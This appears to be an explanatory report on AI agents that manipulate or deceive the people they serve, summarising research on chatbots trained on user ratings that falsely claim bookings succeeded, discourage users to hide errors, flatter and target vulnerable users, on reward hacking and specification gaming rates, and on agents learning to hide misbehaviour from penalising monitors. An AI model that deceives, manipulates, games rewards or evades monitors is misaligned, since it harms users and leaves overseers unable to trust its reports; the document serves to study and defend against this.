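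Even a small doubt can make overriding someone attractive. Suppose an agent can leave a person alone, which is worth 10 by their present wants, or change them into someone who is very easy to satisfy. By the new wants, the changed life is worth 100, and by the old ones it is worth 8. The agent is 95% sure that the old wants remain the right standard, but allows a 5% chance that the new ones count after the change. Changing the person then has an expected value of

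$$0.05\times100+0.95\times8=12.6,$$

which is more than 10. If the person also makes mistakes, the agent may have a reason to take over even when it has no doubt about what they want, because it could pursue their goals more effectively than they do. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework does not yet include a value for self-determination.

### Manipulating an operator in order to help

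An agent that sincerely tries to help someone can also manipulate them because it is wrong about how the manipulation works. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives an example in which an operator is equally likely to prefer any of three options, numbered 0, 1 and 2. The agent is rewarded according to the operator's interests. Before picking an option, it can either ask the operator which one they prefer, or manipulate them and then ask.

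Without manipulation, the operator answers truthfully. Under one model of the operator, manipulation shifts the answer up by one, with 2 wrapping round to 0. An agent that believes this model can manipulate the operator, subtract one from the answer and still pick the right option. Under the other model, the shift goes the other way. (The paper's text says that this second operator always answers truthfully, but the policy it gives as optimal fits a downward shift.)

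| Agent's policy | Value if manipulation shifts the answer up | Value if it shifts the answer down |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulate, then subtract one | More than 2/3 | −2/3 |
| Manipulate, then add one | −2/3 | More than 2/3 |
| Ask honestly and do as told | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 |

If the payoff of "more than 2/3" is 1, for example, an agent that is 90% sure of an upward shift expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2/3 ≈ 0.83 from manipulating. It manipulates because this is more than the 0.67 it would get from being honest. If it is wrong about the shift, the operator would have been better off with the agent switched off.

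Both models predict the same truthful answers from an operator who has not been manipulated, so an agent could study normal conversations indefinitely without learning which model is right. It could find out by manipulating the operator, but the designer wants to prevent that.

### Planning for the worst model

One remedy is to apply the previous section's worst-case planning to a set of plausible human models instead of a set of rewards. In the operator example, each manipulative policy has a worst case of −2/3 and honesty has a worst case of 2/3, so the agent asks honestly.

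Worst-case planning makes the car too cautious. In the first merging example, merging earned the car 9 if the driver braked and −50 if the driver held speed, while waiting earned 4. A car that averages over its models merges whenever it puts the chance of a distracted driver below about 8.5%. A worst-case planner never merges if its set of models includes a distracted driver, so it behaves like the overcautious cars that planning with a model of people was meant to replace.

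The designer must also choose which models to include in the set. Worst-case planning guarantees nothing unless the set includes an accurate model of the person, but the set is useless if it includes every possible explanation of their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that if any reward function might be the true one, every policy has, under some reward function, a loss of at least half the largest loss any policy could incur. Worst-case planning therefore depends on the same kind of normative assumption as the inference it is meant to protect.

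### Using several human models

A designer can also train the agent with many different simulated users, so that a trick that works on only one of them earns little reward. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes training under such variation as the standard remedy when training and use differ. Zeng and colleagues got some benefit from adjusting temperature alone, and suggest adding different underlying models, varied personalities and users who interrupt. The agent usually earns less reward in training with varied users, and running more simulators takes more compute.

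Using a variety of models helps most when they make different mistakes. If four models have independent errors, averaging them halves the typical error, and the overestimate among 100 plans falls from 2.5 to about 1.25. If half the variance of each model's error is shared, the overestimate falls only to about 2.0, and adding more models cannot bring it below about 1.8. Language-model simulators share faults, including a tendency to cooperate too readily.

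Suh and colleagues compared the effects of variety and realism in simulated users. Other language models judged the assistants on a benchmark of real users' requests. The assistant trained with a plain role-played user beat the original in 55.4% of comparisons. Giving the role-played users real opening messages and varied personalities raised this to 61.3%, and training with a simulator based on real users raised it to 68.4%. Using a larger model made the simulator based on real users more useful, but made little difference to the role-played one.

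The designer can also keep one human model out of training and use it only to check the result. If its errors are independent of the training model's, the search does not inflate its estimate of the chosen plan. This protection weakens each time the designer uses the held-out model's scores to make a choice. If all the plans are equally good and the designer picks the one it scores highest out of ten finalists, it will overrate that plan by about 1.5 standard deviations of its error on average. A held-out model also misses any mistake it shares with the training model, so Zhou and colleagues say that agreement among simulators can't replace a check with people.

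### Collecting fresh data

A model fitted to people's reactions to the old agent may mispredict their reactions to the new one, because the new agent does things the old one seldom did. The designer can release the new agent to a small group, record how they react, refit the model and train the agent again. This corrects the errors the planner has just found. The planner may find others in the next round of training, so one round is rarely enough.

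The method of refitting the model also matters. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a small language model to predict what a person would say next in a conversation. When they rewarded it using another language model's judgment of how closely its replies matched the real ones, the judge's scores rose throughout training. But the average log-probability the model gave to people's real replies fell from −3.56 to −4.4, and to −10.2 when it could reason before answering (lower is worse). Training directly on the real replies raised the figure to −1.72, and a version that also rewarded reasoning for making those replies more probable reached −1.24. Refitting a human model with an automated judge may therefore train it to exploit the judge.

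Fresh data are expensive, and collecting them exposes people to an agent whose effects nobody has measured. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then giving people a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. They also recommend using one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and a separate set to evaluate it. A car's designer can't safely collect the most useful data, which would show what happens when a driver fails to brake. Fresh data will also reflect any influence the agent has already had, as with the recommender baselines described earlier.

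### Limiting the search

The designer can also make the agent search less thoroughly by limiting how many plans it considers, stopping training early or penalising departures from a trusted policy. In the experiment with the near-deterministic simulated user, stopping at around step 600 would have avoided most of the later decline on retail tasks. The training reward did not show when to stop, so the designer would have needed a second simulated user or real people to find that point. The main *LOGIGEN* training run set the penalty for departing from the starting model to zero.

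Limiting the search also gives up real improvements. Suppose the plans' true values and the model's errors each have a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 100 plans is worth about 1.8 more than an average plan, and the model overrates it by about 1.8. With only ten plans, both figures fall to about 1.1, so the agent's estimate is more accurate but the person gets a worse plan. The limit is still worthwhile if the extra plans are mostly ones the model has little information about, as in the example with ten unfamiliar plans, where a wider search made the result worse.

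## Testing whether the correction worked

After correcting an agent, a designer will usually count how often it still misbehaves. A lower count can mislead, because the agent may have switched to a tactic the test doesn't recognise, or may still use the old tactic on a few people whom the test seldom includes. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports both problems in chatbots trained on simulated users' ratings.

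### Training a chatbot on its users' ratings

User ratings are free and reflect what customers like, so companies have good reason to train on them. Williams and colleagues tested this kind of training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers trained the chatbot with the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

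They chose four settings in which they expected trouble:

| Setting | The user's situation | What the user rated highly | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Feels drawn to a harmful habit, such as gambling or drinking | Support for giving in | To encourage the habit and leave out its dangers |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, room or table, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not hearing about an error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
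| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky | The conversation after trying it, because the experience was pleasant at first | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their views | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

In the therapy and politics settings, the chatbot learned extreme sycophancy, telling users what they wanted to hear even when it wasn't honest or true. In the other two settings, it learned to deceive users or steer their actions.

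The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The researchers prepared about 128,000 different opening prompts and never used one twice, so the chatbot must have learned general strategies rather than memorised particular users.

### Two users in a hundred

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad advice. This is implausible for therapy, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth, so the researchers split the therapy users into a group that rewarded bad advice and a group that didn't. The chatbot could read notes about each user, which contained hints that users in the first group were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that those in the second made their own decisions.

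Even when the first group was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage that group's harmful habits while giving everyone else sensible advice. This policy earns the most reward because each group gets what it rates highly.

The chatbot could learn to target vulnerable users even when the notes did not mention gullibility. In a variation with equal groups, the only difference was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to target the vulnerable users even faster. In another variation, the opening prompts were identical, so the chatbot had to work out during the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

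An overall average can hide such targeting. Suppose an uncorrected chatbot gives harmful advice to 5% of users, vulnerable or not. After a correction, it does so to 80% of the vulnerable 2% and to 1% of everyone else. The overall rate falls by about half, to 0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 1% ≈ 2.6%, but a vulnerable user is now 16 times as likely to receive harmful advice.

### Filtering out bad conversations

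Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing standard safety data into the training, did little in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the total.

The second was a *veto*. GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it classified as harmful before the chatbot was trained on them. The researchers tried a general question about harm, a list of written principles, and a five-point scale with a cut-off at 2. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every setting.

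In the booking setting, the veto stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had worked. The chatbot instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. Users still didn't find out about the error, even though the veto model could read the tool's error message and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception. A designer who counted only false claims would have concluded that the veto had worked.

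The veto failed for different reasons in different settings. In booking and advice, it missed subtle steering, so harmful conversations stayed in the training data. In therapy and politics, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. A judge that was better at detecting subtle steering would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly warns that training models to be truthful can reward subtler deception.

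### Benchmarks that missed the harm

The researchers also tested their chatbots on two public benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxic language. Training often barely changed the scores, even when all the users rewarded bad behaviour. When 2% of therapy users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original. Mixing in safety data improved the scores without making the therapy chatbot much less harmful, so a developer who relied on the scores would have been wrongly reassured.

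Reading the chatbot's reasoning was not much more help. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

These experiments show that targeting can arise from ordinary training on ratings, but not how often it would arise in practice. Language models played all the users, and the booking tool always failed. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, because training on longer ones was unstable. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study with real people by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead their evaluators on lower-stakes tasks.

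In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened its main reward signal. That account shows that the incentive Williams and colleagues studied can affect a widely used product, though nothing in it suggests that the model singled out vulnerable users.

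### How often models game their tasks

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested frontier models on eight tasks, five of which involved no coding. Some tasks measure gaming by comparing the model's behavior in two situations, which avoids judging any single action. For example, a customer-service agent should give every customer a link for rating it. If it leaves out the link more often with rude customers than with friendly ones, it is probably protecting its ratings. In another task, an email assistant sees a message recommending a better email assistant, and the researchers check whether it hides that message more often than one recommending a better Slack assistant.

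Every model gamed at least some of the time in most of the tasks. In four open models, gaming rose by 32% to 170% after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the others. Much of this training uses coding problems, so the increase on other tasks could grow as developers train agents on a wider range of work.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits, such as a hidden file containing the answer, in 21 text-based games so that software could record exactly when a model used one. Twelve models used an exploit in 17.2% of runs on average, from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The rarest exploit, at 3.8%, was inserting text into an opponent's prompt, which was also the closest to manipulating someone.

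Rates can be much higher on difficult coding tasks. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a September review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack an early version of one benchmark in about 80% of its attempts. In another audit, Claude Opus 4.8 Max retrieved a known answer for 63% of its successful solutions. Rogero finds that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, but that the evidence is mixed on whether they hack more often. Two comparisons found that they generally do, each with one model family as an exception, and a third found the opposite.

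Coding results are a poor guide to how a model will treat people, and even a good result on one task that involves influence predicts little about another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ranked six frontier models by how much they manipulated others in five tasks, including bargaining, debate and sales. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, close to zero. A designer therefore has to test a correction on the task people will use the agent for.

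### Penalising what a monitor detects

A *monitor* is a second system that flags suspected misbehaviour, usually a language model that reads the agent's answers or a detector that reads the agent's internal activity. Penalising the agent for what the monitor flags can teach it to hide misbehaviour, so a drop in flags could mean that the agent is misbehaving less or only hiding it better.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) looked for ways to make such penalties work. In one of their three environments, a small model answered patients' medical questions, some of which suggested a wrong diagnosis. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, but agreeing with the patient's mistake earned 0.5, so the model became more sycophantic as it trained.

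Simple penalties gave limited protection, and a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. Wong and colleagues got better results by making the monitor more sensitive, using a more capable judge and replacing some hard questions with easier ones. In the medical setting, these changes reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward. But no method in the study fully removed reward hacking without affecting performance, and they recommend designing the task carefully as well as monitoring.

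A designer who has trained against one monitor should check the result with another, though the two may share blind spots. How useful this check is depends on the behaviour. *EvilGenie* (2025) found language-model judges highly effective at spotting unambiguous reward hacking in code. Manipulation is harder to recognise. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked judges to identify replies that exploited something a customer had disclosed. Judges without special training averaged at most 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors trained for the task reached 79%, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data.

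### Changing the instructions instead of the reward

Telling an agent not to exploit people is far cheaper than retraining it. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried adding different sentences to a programming task. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Added instruction | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
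| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

All five figures are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 runs per wording. With so few runs, a difference of 10 points could easily be due to chance, so we can't tell from the table which wording was best, only that none solved the problem. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found hacking in all ten runs of OpenAI's o3 on a task of the same kind.

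Instructions reduced hacking more in the 2026 studies. Roth and colleagues found that forbidding it lowered the rate of hacking in all five models they tested, though not to zero. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues named the exploit to avoid, gaming almost disappeared in a sales task but fell much less in coding. They point out that designers seldom know every exploit in advance, so they could not write such specific instructions.

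Zaman and colleagues compared instructions with incentives. In their bargaining task, two agents split 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claimed to value them. An agent could lose points for exaggerating, and when the penalty was high enough to make lying a losing strategy, the five reasoning models almost stopped lying. The average effect of the incentive was 0.250 in bargaining and 0.181 in a committee task where the agent's candidate could win or lose. In four other tasks, where the prompt only restated or emphasised a goal the agent already had, the average effect was between 0.010 and 0.079. Zaman and colleagues conclude that stating an incentive has little effect unless the reward or the rules of the task change too.

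That conclusion is a little too strong. The paper warns that effect sizes are not directly comparable across tasks. The 0.079 from the email-sorting task is also an average, and the effects for Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.203) and Grok 4 (0.187) were about as large as in the committee task. Nobody retrained the models, so the experiment compares ways of describing a task and does not test a change to the training reward. It is still good evidence against relying on a sentence such as "user welfare is your main metric" to correct an agent whose training rewarded something else.

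*Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction during training that explicitly allows or requests the behaviour the faulty reward encourages, then removes it after training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that the model then associates the behaviour with that prompt and not with normal use. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models exploited a loophole at rates near 100% with the training instruction and almost never without it.

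Rogero describes work by the AI company Anthropic in which models that learned to reward hack also became more prone to deception and sabotage. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Inoculation prompting worked better, and Anthropic's researchers recommend it as one defence among several, but it has known gaps and researchers don't yet understand well why it works. A chatbot trained under the instruction "this user wants flattery" might flatter again if a real user asked for reassurance in similar words. The designer should therefore test the chatbot with prompts that resemble the training instruction as well as with ordinary ones.

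### A test procedure

Before training begins, the designer should choose the measures and decide which results would count as failure. The designer can then compare the corrected agent, the uncorrected agent and taking no action on the same cases. These should include conversations like the ones used in training, because Williams and colleagues' chatbots showed habits there that the public benchmarks did not detect.

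| Test | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|
| Measure the person's interest in a way that training never used | The training reward rises, but this measure falls or is no better than with the uncorrected agent |
| Replace the human model with a different one, and then with real people | Most of the improvement disappears |
| Report people who are easier to influence separately | Harm to them has not fallen, or training has raised it more than for otherwise similar people |
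| Run episodes much longer than those in training | Harm first appears, or keeps growing, in the later steps |
| Compare the agent with inaction | People end up worse off than without the agent, or the agent no longer does its job |

A held-out measure should assess the outcome for the person, not a particular kind of misconduct. For the booking chatbot, it could be whether the user ended up with a ticket or at least knew they didn't have one. That would have caught both the false claims and the attempts to put people off. If the agent can change what someone wants, the designer should also score the outcome by the preferences the person had beforehand.

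The second human model should come from a different developer, since an agent can learn the habits of one simulated user. In trials with real people, the designer should record both how often the agent tries to manipulate them and how often it succeeds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured both in experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. It found that how often a model tries does not reliably predict how well it succeeds (cited by Jiang and colleagues). An agent could therefore make fewer attempts and still affect people just as much.

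Jiang and colleagues also offer a good way to test for targeting. They wrote pairs of customer messages that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". They compared each model's replies with and without a hidden sales goal. To test a correction, a designer could compare replies before and after training instead. If $h$ is the rate of harmful replies, the targeting effect is

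$$\tau=\big(h_{\text{vulnerable}}^{\text{after}}-h_{\text{vulnerable}}^{\text{before}}\big)-\big(h_{\text{control}}^{\text{after}}-h_{\text{control}}^{\text{before}}\big).$$

If training raises the rate from 2% to 20% for vulnerable customers and from 2% to 8% for the others, the effect $\tau$ is 18 − 6 = 12 percentage points. The designer should report the separate rates too, because $\tau$ is zero when an agent harms everyone equally.

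A test should cover several kinds of vulnerability, because it is hard to guess who will be at risk. With an openly stated sales goal, the nine open models in the study exploited customers under financial strain 10.4 points more than their controls, and distressed customers 6.7 points more. But they exploited customers who knew little about the subject 3.4 points less than knowledgeable ones, and whether customers had anyone to ask made no difference.

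The test also needs enough people of each kind. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 1,000 conversations will include only about 20 with vulnerable users. If none of those 20 shows harm, the true rate of harm among vulnerable users could still be up to 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 conversations with vulnerable users, none of them showing harm.

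Tests need longer episodes because some exploits take time to find. When Roth and colleagues had models play ten games in a row and keep their memory between games, the models often played several games before their first hack, then almost always hacked again. A test of one or two games would have missed many of these hacks. Agents trained with a short horizon, as in MONA, also need longer tests because they may have learned longer exploits in earlier training.

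To compare the agent with inaction, the designer could compare an advice chatbot's users with people who make the same decision without it, and a recommender's users with people who have a chronological feed. The designer should also check that the corrected agent still does its job, because an agent that refused every request could pass the tests for targeting and for harm in long episodes.
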